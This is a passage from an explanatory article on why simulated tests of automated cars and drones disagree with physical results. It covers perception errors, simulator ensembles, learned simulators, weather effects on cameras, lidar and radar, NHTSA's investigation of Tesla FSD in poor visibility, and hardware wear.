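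Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of the path errors because it used a real moving car. The exception was stopping distance, which was 5 centimetres longer than the real distance of 18 centimetres. The camera system still failed all five hard runs, so errors in the car's motion can't explain those false alarms. Both the software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests used simulated images. Simulated views of the obstacles scored 0.21 for structural similarity to real ones, where 1 means identical. The network driving the car had been trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were unlike any in its training data.

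For the depth-sensor system, the team could test the cause directly by bypassing the sensor and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. Over eight runs each, neither the real car nor the simulated one failed, and the distance between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real car's failures had therefore come from errors in perceiving the obstacles, which did not show up in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner than the real sensor's.

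Errors in perception thus changed the car's behaviour more than errors in motion did. Unrealistic images caused false alarms on the familiar track, but in the new room the same simulator caused false confidence, because its static visuals did not reproduce the changes that caused errors in the real camera system. Because the simulator was wrong in both directions, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to its results.

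Mixed reality did well partly because most of each image came from the real camera, which makes a high similarity score (0.93 for obstacles) unsurprising. The weak point is the virtual part of the image. When the team compared the outlines of virtual obstacles with those of real ones in the same positions, the overlap for a pair of obstacles fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres. The method also needs a real vehicle and precise tracking, so it can't provide the millions of runs that developers use simulation for.

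### From model cars to full-size vehicles

The failure rates of a model car don't carry over to a full-size vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their model car may not capture physical effects such as suspension behaviour and weight distribution. Their simulator was also not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap for the camera system. They expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though to a different degree, but they did not test this.

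Braking shows how much scale matters. At the model car's speed of roughly half a metre per second, the braking formula from the first section gives a stopping distance of under 2 centimetres on a surface with a μ of 0.8. The car took 18 centimetres, so something other than tyre grip determined where it stopped. Halving the grip would have made little difference, whereas it doubles the stopping distance of a full-size car under full braking. A team could therefore run hundreds of paired tests with a model car without discovering that its simulator gives wet roads the same grip as dry ones.

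Perception doesn't scale simply either. The model car reacted to obstacles a metre or two away under indoor lighting, while a car at 60 km/h has to detect them tens of metres ahead, in sunlight, darkness and rain. The causes of the differences between simulated and physical results may still carry over to full-size cars. Any network trained on real images may behave differently on synthetic ones, and any simulator that supplies perfect obstacle positions will hide perception errors. But each developer has to measure the size of these effects on its own vehicle.

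Researchers have done little to establish when a small vehicle can replace a full-size one in tests. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 76 used full-size vehicles and nine used small vehicles or robots, but only one examined whether a small platform is a valid substitute.

### When simulators disagree with one another

Physical tests are expensive, so some researchers have compared simulators with each other instead. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, show that the choice of simulator can change a test's result. They ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two. Sorokin and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC,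 in which a pedestrian-detection system produced different safety violations in each.

The BeamNG simulator models vehicles as soft bodies that deform, while Udacity and Donkey treat them as rigid. The three simulators also draw the road differently, and small timing differences between a simulator and the driving software can change a test's outcome. Most developers use a simulator as it comes and can't easily trace why results differ.

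Sorokin and colleagues propose trusting a failure only if it occurs in several simulators. Their method, MultiSim, searches for difficult roads with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. It runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, by similar amounts. A third simulator, not used in the search, then runs a sample of the failures five times each, and a failure counts as valid only if the car fails every time.

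Across three lane-keeping systems, an average of 70% of the failures found by MultiSim were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results. Part of the advantage over single-simulator searches comes from the comparison itself, because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation from one more, whereas those from a single simulator needed confirmation from two. For one of the three systems, the best single simulator found about as many valid failures as the best pair, but the pair would have given engineers fewer invalid failures to investigate.

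The results also depended heavily on the choice of simulators. BeamNG and Donkey together produced 99% valid failures for one driving system and only about 25% for another. Udacity was used to check the failures in both cases, and its simulated car steers less sharply than the other two. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Udacity seemed more reliable for checking failures than for helping to find them. A car that can't steer well will fail on many difficult roads, so a simulator with such a car will confirm many failures whether or not a real car would have them.

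The study used no physical car, so "valid" means only that the simulators' results agreed. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that researchers have not established that such agreement implies agreement with physical results.

One reason is that simulators can share an omission. Suppose each of three simulators wrongly passes 10% of scenarios, and their errors are independent. All three will wrongly pass the same scenario only once in 1,000 times. Now suppose that 2% of scenarios involve a slippery road on which the real car fails, and that none of the simulators models the slipperiness. All three will pass the car in those scenarios, so they will be wrong together at least 2% of the time, which is 20 times as often. Adding a fourth simulator with the same omission would not reduce that 2%. In the MultiSim experiment, the researchers deliberately gave all three simulators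 the same sunny weather and dry-looking asphalt, so no vote among them could show what the lane-keeping software would do in rain.

The method reduces false alarms by setting aside failures that only some simulators report, but this also creates a problem for certification because some of those failures may be real. The software-in-the-loop tests of the model car missed all seven real failures, so a rule that counted only failures that these tests also reported would have discarded them all. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements and skip those roads, and found that the predicted disagreements lay between the roads the car passed and the roads it failed. Skipping them makes sense when the aim is to find clear-cut faults quickly, but a certifier would want to test them, since they are the roads where a physical test is most needed to show whether the car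 passes or fails.

### Starting from a real flight

Another way to keep a simulator close to reality is to reproduce a physical run. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Lugano, develops this approach for drones. A program called Surrealist takes the log of a real flight, including the drone's path and sensor readings, and searches for a simulated test that reproduces the drone's behaviour. It then makes that test harder and looks for versions in which the drone comes too close to an obstacle or crashes.

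The approach has an advantage over inventing scenarios from scratch because every search starts from a situation in which the simulated and real drones behaved alike. But they can match for the wrong reason. If the simulated drone turns too slowly, for example, the search might compensate by placing an obstacle slightly further away. The simulated path then fits the log even though the drone model is still wrong, and the error may reappear once the program moves the obstacle. The harder tests also differ most from the recorded flight, so passing one is weaker evidence than the match with the original flight. A crash in one is still a good reason to repeat the scenario with a real drone.

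ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged inspection robots, used an adapted version of the method for six months. It exposed faults in the robot's algorithms that manual testing had missed, and the engineers made it a required check before each software release. These results don't show how often a passing result holds on the physical robot.

MazraehKhatiri adds a monitor that watches the drone in flight. A neural network learns the normal pattern of the control signals, and the monitor warns when the pattern becomes unusual. Up to 89% of unsafe states in the study followed such unusual patterns, and the warning came up to 50 seconds in advance. Engineers can feed the flagged situations back into Surrealist to add simulated test scenarios that nobody had to think of beforehand.

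### Simulators that learn from driving logs

Surrealist adjusts a conventional simulator until it fits a log. Learned simulators, of which there are two main kinds, build the simulated world itself from recorded data.

Neural rendering reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions and draws it from new viewpoints. In one version, a neural network learns the colour and density of every point in the scene. In another, called Gaussian splatting, the program represents the scene as many small, translucent blobs and adjusts their position, shape and colour until the drawn images match the recorded ones.

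A world model is a neural network trained on driving logs. Given recent sensor data and the car's next action, it predicts the sensor data that should follow. It can therefore generate traffic as well as scenery, and adjust both when the car brakes or turns.

Both kinds address unrealistic sensor data, the problem that did the most harm in the model-car experiment. A reconstructed street contains the worn paint, clutter and odd lighting that designers of conventional simulators tend to leave out. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that such methods can introduce visual errors and invented objects, and that they take more computing time. They add that more realistic images do not correct a poor model of the car's motion.

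For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. Some saw promise in Gaussian splatting but said it still has difficulty reproducing physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape. One engineer pointed to growing investment in world models, which could eventually bring simulation, training and testing closer together.

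The deeper limitation of a learned simulator is that its logs provide evidence only about what they recorded. Suppose a car recorded a street while driving straight along its lane, and the software under test now swerves two metres to the left. The simulator has to draw the side of a parked van that no camera recorded and predict how an oncoming driver would react to a swerve that never happened. It may do both convincingly, but the log contains nothing to check the results against. The 2026 review also notes that a simulator that matches recorded observations may still be wrong as soon as the car leaves the recorded path.

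The problem is worse for rare events, because the logs may not contain them at all. A world model may still generate something like a missing event by combining features of other scenes. Engineers can use these generated scenes to look for weaknesses in the driving software, but they can't treat the car's success rate in them as a measurement of how it would perform on the road.

Developers often train the driving software on the same logs, so an event missing from the logs is missing from both the software's training and its test. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend evaluating a learned simulator on data that trained neither the simulator nor the driving software. They want the evaluation to cover new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors. Withheld logs can test some of this, but to test what happens off the recorded path, a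 team has to drive a real vehicle off that path on a closed track and compare its sensor data with the simulator's prediction.

### What researchers and companies measure

Few figures exist on how often verdicts hold because most studies have looked for ways to reduce the gap. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, and 103 of those do not also measure it. Of these 103, 15 contain no substantive evaluation of whether the method worked.

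Most of the others evaluate their methods, and 132 of all the studies compare simulated results directly with real ones, but these comparisons usually don't cover whether the vehicle passed the test. The review sorts the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Sensor data is the most common, with 107 studies, while 34 report a safety outcome of any kind and only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and three cover all four.

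A study needs measurements from several families to follow an error from its source to its consequence. A simulator may produce poor images that don't affect the driving, or a slight delay that turns a near miss into a collision. A study that measures only image quality can't distinguish between these cases. Even a study that covers several families may not trace how one difference led to another. The model-car experiment traced such a link by bypassing the depth sensor.

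Other researchers usually can't fill the gap by reanalysing the results, because 188 of the studies (80%) have no public code, data or other material. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018. It leaves out industrial reports and unpublished test campaigns, so companies may have better figures than the published research suggests.

The interviews by Song and colleagues give some idea of company practice, although the researchers interviewed only nine people and recruited seven of them through existing contacts. The participants judged a simulator by its purpose, which is consistent with the York guidance in the first section. They treated the gap between simulation and reality as a problem they could narrow but had not solved, and they had no established way to decide when a set of scenarios was realistic or complete enough.

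One engineer described how simulated and physical results can differ even when the simulator is accurate. Developers usually build a neural network on powerful computers, then convert and compress it to run on the smaller computer in the vehicle. The converted network may respond more slowly or give different outputs. If a team simulates the original network and drives the converted one, differences between the paired tests will reflect both the simulator's errors and the changes in the software. To separate them, the team has to run the converted network in the simulator as well.

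## Why do simulators miss sensor failures in bad weather?

Simulators tend to reproduce the steady loss of light over distance, which is the part of bad weather that is easiest to calculate. They often leave out what water, ice and sunlight do on the road surface, in the air just ahead of the car and on the sensor itself. Most of the misleading results in the previous section's model-car experiment were traced to unrealistic sensor data, even though that car drove indoors in clear air.

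Automated cars observe their surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar, although some use only one or two of these. A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and a radar does the same with radio waves. Rain affects each sensor differently, so a simulator needs a separate rain model for each, and all the models must describe the same rain.

### Cameras

Fog reduces contrast by weakening the light that travels from an object to the camera and scattering daylight into the lens from other directions. Visibility is roughly the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky. If visibility is 50 metres, a dark car keeps about 30% of its contrast at 20 metres and 17% at 30 metres. A simulator can calculate this loss easily, because it depends only on the visibility and the distance to the object in each pixel.

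Rain is harder to simulate. Each drop on the lens or windscreen bends the light behind it and distorts a patch of the image until the drop runs off or a wiper removes it. Other vehicles throw up spray, which changes from moment to moment. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a labelled set of real camera, lidar and radar recordings, shows how these effects combine. A test car followed a small car or a large van on a wet surface at 50 to 130 km/h and a distance of 20 to 30 metres. In some images the wipers cover part of the view, and in others spray blurs the vehicle ahead. Direct sunlight or its reflection off the wet road can overexpose part of the image and hide the vehicle completely.

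Glare can blind a camera when the sun is low, the road is wet and a vehicle is in the wrong place, but a simulator that treats weather and time of day as separate visual effects may never produce that combination. Glare also depends on the lens, the dirt on the glass and how the camera adjusts its exposure. Predicting whether the sun will blind a particular camera requires measurements of that camera, but many driving simulators run on game engines, whose developers designed glare to look right to a player.

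### Lidar in fog

The extinction coefficient, α, describes how quickly fog removes light from a beam. After d metres, a fraction e^(−αd) of the light remains. At a distance equal to the visibility V, 5% remains, so

α = −ln(0.05)/V ≈ 3.0/V

When visibility is 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre. A lidar pulse has to reach the target and come back, so the fog weakens it twice. Compared with clear air, the strength of the echo from a target R metres away is

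e^(−2αR)

For a target at 50 metres, the fraction of the clear-air echo that remains is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. The fraction is the same for any target at the limit of visibility, however thick the fog, because 5% of the light reaches the target and 5% of that returns. The table shows the fraction at other distances.

| Visibility | Target at 10 m | Target at 20 m | Target at 30 m | Target at 50 m |
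|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 74% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 m | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| 50 m | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.25% |

An echo also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark car 200 metres away on a clear day. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, its range is the distance at which the benefit of being closer cancels the loss from the fog:

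(200/R)² × e^(−0.12R) = 1

The solution is about 31 metres. The car in the first section needed about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a wet road, so it would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully at the moment of detection.

The exponential also makes the simulated echo sensitive to small errors in the visibility setting. If a tester sets visibility to 50 metres when it is actually 40, the real echo from 50 metres away is 4.5 times weaker than the simulated one.

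### What the lidar formula leaves out

Fog weakens the lidar echo from a target and also scatters some of the light straight back to the sensor, an effect called backscatter. If visibility is 50 metres and a lidar fires a 5-nanosecond pulse at a dark target 50 metres away that reflects 10% of the light, the fog 5 metres in front of the sensor returns well over a thousand times as much light as the target, assuming a typical backscatter value for water droplets. In many lidars, the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not fully overlap at such short range, which reduces the difference but may not remove it.

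The receiver then determines whether the lidar reports the fog, the target or nothing. Many lidars can report the first, strongest or last echo of each pulse. In this example the strongest echo is the fog, which would appear as an object 5 metres ahead, while the last might be the target if it rises above the noise. Manufacturers also add filters that discard weak or isolated points, and they seldom publish how these work. A simulator that models the fog correctly but the filter incorrectly can therefore make the car brake for fog that the real lidar would have filtered out. It can also make the car seem safer than it is by keeping a faint echo from the target that the real lidar would have discarded.

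Real fog is also patchy, but the formula assumes it is uniform. Suppose a roadside instrument measures 200 metres of visibility, but 30 of the 50 metres between the car and its target lie in a bank where visibility is 50 metres. The echo falls to 1.5% of its clear-air strength, whereas the formula gives 22% using the instrument's reading. A simulator with the same fog everywhere also never tests how the software copes with the change as the car enters the bank.

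Water or dirt on the sensor's window weakens the beam on the way out and again on the way back, so a film that lets through half the light leaves a quarter of the echo. This halves the example lidar's clear-air range to 100 metres and cuts its range in the fog from 31 to about 24 metres. Cleaning removes the film but doesn't fix lasting damage to the window or slow drift in the sensor. The amount of water and dirt on the window depends on the car's speed, the airflow around the sensor, the washer and the traffic ahead, so a tester can't work it out from the rainfall alone.

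Wet ground is another cause of lost lidar data, and *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) identifies it as the main reason that points on the road disappear from recordings in bad weather. The paper models the water as a thin layer and traces individual rays through it. At a shallow angle, the layer acts like a mirror and reflects most of the light away from the sensor. By standard optics, if the lidar is mounted 1.8 metres above the road, the water reflects about 14% of the light at a point 5 metres ahead and 57% at 20 metres. Because the light crosses the water surface twice, at most about 18% of the dry-road echo can return from 20 metres.

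A puddle can also create false objects by acting as a mirror. A lidar pulse may bounce off the water, hit the back of a van and return by the same route, and the lidar then records a point below the road surface.

Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and further apart than fog droplets. They usually weaken the beam less, but a single drop or flake near the sensor can return enough light to register as a point. Spray is denser and moves behind a vehicle, so object-detection software may mistake it for something solid.

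### Radar

Automotive radar commonly works at about 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is nearly 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than that and barely affect the signal, which is the main reason to add radar to a car that has cameras. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so they weaken the signal and reflect some of it back as clutter. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, the loss is about 10 decibels per kilometre. For a target 100 metres away, the signal travels 200 metres and loses about 2 decibels, which leaves about 63% of the echo's power.

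Water on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than rain in the air does, because liquid water absorbs strongly at the radar's frequency. A continuous film only a tenth of a millimetre thick absorbs nearly half the signal on each pass, so less than 30% remains after the signal has gone out and back. Wet snow and slush can block the sensor. A simulator that models only the rain between the car and the target will therefore make radar seem more reliable in bad weather than it is.

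Developers combine sensors so that one might work when another fails. A simulated test is only useful if the failures coincide as they do in reality. A lorry's spray can blur the camera, fill the lidar data with false points and wet the radar's cover within the same second. If the simulator adds these faults independently, they will seldom occur together, and the combined system will look safer than it is.

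### How simulators add weather

Some developers build a physical model of the weather inside the simulator. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) does this for rain and spray in CARLA, the open-source simulator from the first section, generating spray particles as the vehicles move. The paper traces the approach to research by Weir, who divided spray into four mechanisms: the tyre pushes water forwards, squeezes it out sideways, picks it up in the tread or carries it as a clinging film. A physical model is useful because testers can change the speed or the amount of water and get a new result. But they have to measure quantities for each mechanism, such as the depth of water on the road and the size of the drops, and a wrong value can make the whole cloud too thin.

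*Simulating road spray effects in automotive lidar sensor models* (Linnhoff et al., 2022) analyses how spray disturbs real lidar data and presents a method that generates spray in clusters. The clustering matters because object-detection software groups neighbouring points into objects. A hundred false points scattered evenly around the car may do no harm, but the same hundred clumped behind a van could look like another vehicle.

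Another approach is to add weather to recordings made on clear days. For each point in a real lidar scan, the program calculates how much fog or snow would weaken the echo. It removes the points that would become too faint and adds false ones of the kind fog or snow would produce. The street, the vehicles and the sensor's clear-weather quirks are real. However, the recording contains only the sensor's output, so the program has to estimate the raw signal behind each point. The other drivers behave as they did in clear weather, and the test is open-loop, meaning that the system's decisions don't change what happens next in the recording.

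Developers can also train a neural network to turn clear images or lidar scans into rainy ones. Nobody can record the same moment in both sunshine and rain, so the network usually learns from unrelated examples of each. It may add convincing drops and reflections but leave a distant pedestrian as visible as before, because its training didn't measure how visible a pedestrian should be in rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues count such images as synthetic even when the network learned their appearance from real recordings.

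Researchers often check simulated weather by training detection software on it and testing the software in real weather. Linnhoff and colleagues, for example, evaluated how much artificial spray improved lidar detectors. An improvement shows that the simulated data are useful for training, but not that a detector will miss the same objects in simulated and real spray, as a safety test requires. Exaggerated spray might even make better training data than realistic spray, because it prepares the software for worse conditions than it will meet.

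A stricter check compares individual detections. The test team places the same target at the same distance in simulated and real weather, measures the visibility, and counts how often the software detects the target in each. Natural fog makes this difficult because it is hard to predict and changes between runs. Many developers instead compare statistics from large sets of recordings.

### Tuning simulated fog to real recordings

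Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, used the statistical approach for drones that fly through caves and collapsed buildings. They were developing a method to keep a drone a safe distance from obstacles when dust, smoke or fog impairs its sensors. No set of real recordings had everything they needed to test it, including a map of the true obstacles and several sensors degrading together, so they built a test harness around an existing flight simulator.

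The harness has four layers. The flight simulator supplies the drone's motion and camera view, and a second layer adds lidar and thermal-camera data. A third layer degrades the data from every sensor using a single setting for fog density, so the sensors get worse together. This setting is the extinction coefficient from the lidar example, calculated as 2.996 divided by the visibility. The fourth layer adjusts the remaining parameters until the simulated data resemble real recordings, using 8,970 recordings from roads in bad weather for the lidar and a forest data set for the thermal camera. The program calculates the true distances to obstacles separately, from the shape of the scene, so an error in the simulated fog cannot change the distances that the researchers use to check the sensors.

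Kim and Kim report that the simulated loss of light matches the exponential formula to 98.9% at a visibility of 3 metres. In the first section's terms, checking the simulation against a formula is verification, while comparing it with real recordings is closer to validation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the simulated and real data was 0.138 for lidar in fog and 0.150 for the thermal camera. To find this distance, one compares the share of each data set that lies below a given value and takes the largest difference across all values, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

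Even a distance of 0.138 can matter for safety. Suppose the software misses an object whenever one measured quantity, such as the strength of the echo, falls below a threshold. If the distance for that quantity is 0.138, the simulated and real miss rates can differ by up to 13.8 percentage points, so a simulated miss rate of 5% could mean a real one of nearly 19%. The fit is also to fog that has already been recorded, and a different lidar on a different road would be a harder test.

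Kim and Kim compared two safety margins on the road recordings. One ignored the weather and was set to cover the error in the measured distance to obstacles 90% of the time. The other grew as the lidar lost echoes. The table shows how often each was large enough in real weather.

| Real weather | Recordings | Single margin | Margin adapted to visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 624 | 90.7% | 90.1% |
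| Light fog | 354 | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Dense fog | 202 | 76.2% | 92.6% |
| Snow | 530 | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| Rain | 308 | 89.6% | 83.1% |

The single margin would pass a test done only in clear weather, but in dense fog it was too small in almost a quarter of the recordings. Adapting the margin to the weather solved the problem in fog but did worse than the single margin in rain. A version given the correct weather label for each recording also reached only 83.1% in rain, so misjudging the weather does not explain the shortfall. The reason may be that "rain" covers very different conditions, and the rainy recordings used to set the margin were unlike those used to test it. A simulator tuned to one set of rainy recordings could have the same weakness.

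A flaw in the simulator made one method look more reliable than it was. The simulator did not stop the drone at walls, so a drone could pass through rock and still reach its goal. One of the older methods that Kim and Kim tested for comparison appeared to succeed in 42 of 50 flights, but only 35 remained after they excluded flights that had gone through a wall. Their own method succeeded in 49 of 50, but all of these flights were in one simulated cave. The simulator rendered only the depth camera's data, while the lidar and thermal data were calculated from the cave's geometry.

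Kim and Kim treat simulated fog with visibility below 8 metres as a stress test and make no physical claims about it. They describe fog with visibility of 1 to 8 metres as 10 to 75 times denser than real fog, and at 2 metres or less, backscatter artefacts dominate the results.

### Fog chambers and rain rigs

Testers can produce artificial rain and fog with sprinklers and fog chambers. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) cites a 2016 method for testing car sensors in artificial rain and a 2017 method for producing repeatable fog. These tests expose real sensors to real water, and testers can repeat them year-round. Artificial weather still differs from natural weather, so testers need to measure that difference too.

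One difference comes from the chamber's length, because no single fog density can reproduce both the light loss and the backscatter of a longer path. Suppose a team wants to reproduce a target 100 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility, but its chamber is 30 metres long. To get the same light loss over the shorter distance, the team has to thicken the fog until visibility is 30 metres. The fog near the sensor is then more than three times as dense as it should be and returns more than three times as much backscatter.

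Artificial fog in a test chamber may have droplets of a different size from natural fog, and it settles during the test. Large raindrops need to fall more than ten metres to approach their full speed, so drops from a low sprinkler hit the windscreen more slowly than real ones. The car usually stands still or drives slowly, without the airflow that spreads water over a sensor at 100 km/h. A closed chamber also has no low sun. A simulator that agrees perfectly with chamber results may therefore reproduce the conditions in the chamber rather than real weather. Chamber tests are most useful for measuring single effects, such as the backscatter from a known density of fog, which developers can then put into a model and check outdoors.

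### The US investigation of Tesla

The clearest official record of sensors failing in poor visibility on public roads comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise at all times, and it relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

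NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a person and one that injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is concerned about glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust.

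Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

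In these crashes, the cameras lost sight of the road and the software did not detect the loss in time. A simulator needs much more detail to test the software's failure than the cameras' failure. It has to show how an image deteriorates over several seconds as a car enters fog or turns towards the sun, because the warning has to come early. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 56 metres before braking. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 40 metres away, a warning issued when the car appears comes too late, so the software has to react to the fog itself.

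Making the software more sensitive also makes it warn or slow down more often for harmless haze. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how often the detection software was right and wrong, how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training and test data, and what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking. It also asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the density of the fog where known. A developer would need the same measurements to validate a weather simulator.

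In the letter, NHTSA also requests Tesla's tests and simulations of the problem and everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Another request is for information about a 2024 update that changed the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) cites Tesla figures from more than 230,000 scenario tests in several European countries, with a success rate of 98% overall and above 98% in rain and fog. These figures do not contradict NHTSA's findings, because a 98% success rate still allows one failure in every 50 tests, and a single figure for all fog does not separate light haze from 50 metres of visibility.

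NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation, and includes six more incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for all or part of eight answers, including the one on tests and simulations. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as under way, and news coverage up to early December mentions neither a recall nor a closure. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean a decision by September 2027.

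## What does simulation leave out about hardware that wears and breaks?

Most simulators leave out the age of the hardware, so in a typical simulated test every part works as it did when new. A sensor that fog blocks recovers when the fog clears, but a worn bearing or a corroded connector stays faulty until someone repairs it, and usually gets worse in the meantime.

Simulation leaves out wear for practical reasons. Developers take the properties of a simulated camera or brake from a data sheet or from measurements of a few new units. A simulated test lasts minutes, and the program restores the vehicle to its starting condition before each run, so even ten thousand runs add no wear. To simulate an old vehicle, a developer would need to know how each part changes over years of use, and nobody has that data yet for a new design.

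*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, warns that world models, which learn to simulate from recorded data, may also omit hardware degradation. They may then predict movements that look safe but fail on the real machine. This is partly because public data sets of difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware or calibration faults (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

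### Sensors that drift and age

Vibration, heat or a minor knock can turn a sensor slightly in its mount. A lidar turned one degree to the side places an object 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres from its true position, so a car parked at the kerb could appear to be in the lane.

A tilted camera can cause larger errors. Some camera systems estimate distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the base of an obstacle 50 metres away is 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the camera tilts by half a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the calculated distance is 71 or 39 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

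Misalignment can also disable safety functions. Autoblog's *Tesla recalls Model S, X and Y for misaligned cameras* (2023) describes a recall of 1,337 cars whose forward-facing cameras might point at the wrong vertical angle. According to Tesla's *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment*, this could make automatic emergency braking and lane keeping unavailable without alerting the driver. The recall concerned camera setup rather than wear, but a mount that shifts in use could produce the same angle.

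Ageing optics reduce what a sensor can detect. Scratches on a lens scatter light from headlamps and low sun, so glare hides objects that a new camera would show. Possenti and colleagues note that an ageing laser shortens a lidar's detection range and an ageing detector adds false points. If the laser loses half its power, the example lidar from the previous section detects a dark car at 141 metres in clear air instead of 200.

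Software can easily detect a dead camera because the image disappears. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that gradual faults are harder to detect because the sensor's output remains plausible while its accuracy declines.

### Connectors, processors and memory

A loose or corroded connector can briefly interrupt power or data whenever the car hits a bump. The driving software may then lose a few camera images, or the sensor may restart and send nothing for several seconds. A technician who checks the parked car may find nothing wrong.

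Processors slow themselves down when they overheat. Suppose a driving computer takes 80 milliseconds to process a camera image, and a new image arrives every 100 milliseconds. If overheating raises the processing time to 120 milliseconds, the computer has to skip one image in six or work on increasingly outdated images. A simulation run on a desktop workstation in an air-conditioned office would not reveal this problem.

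Simulators omit memory errors for reasons similar to those for omitting wear. A neutron produced by cosmic radiation can flip a single bit in memory without damaging the chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. If the software stores a steering command of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format, one flip changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while another turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but it does not protect every calculation inside the processor.

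### Batteries, motors, brakes and tyres

An old battery stores less energy and has a higher internal resistance, so its voltage drops further under load. Suppose a drone has a 22-volt battery with a resistance of 20 milliohms when new. If a gust makes the motors draw 100 amps, the voltage drops by 2 volts. Once ageing has doubled the resistance, the same gust causes a drop of 4 volts, and the drone may shut down with plenty of charge left.

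A worn motor produces less thrust, but it can also disturb the sensors. *Uvify IFO* (2025), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a probable example. During a display by 540 drones in Durham, vibration in one of them led to false position and altitude estimates. The operator, the manufacturer and the software developers agreed that a worn motor was a possible cause. The drone's software calculated that it was descending and applied more thrust, so it climbed to 196 metres and left its geofence, the boundary programmed into its controls. The motors then cut out automatically, and the drone fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear. A simulator that models motor wear only as lost thrust could not reproduce this failure, because it leaves out how vibration reaches the sensors.

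Worn or overheated brakes lengthen a stop. In the first section's example, a car brakes from 60 km/h for an obstacle 30 metres away on a dry road. With a brake response time of 0.3 seconds, a car with new brakes stops in about 23 metres. If worn or overheated brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², instead of nearly 8 m/s², it needs 33 metres and hits the obstacle. A car whose software still assumes new brakes will also follow other vehicles too closely.

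Worn tyres clear less water, so they grip less on wet roads. They also turn more often over the same distance, about 2% more for a tyre with a 340-millimetre radius that has lost 6.4 millimetres of tread. If the software estimates distance from wheel turns without correcting for this difference, its position estimate will be off by 19 metres after a kilometre in a tunnel without a satellite signal.

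### A drone that lost power with a charged battery

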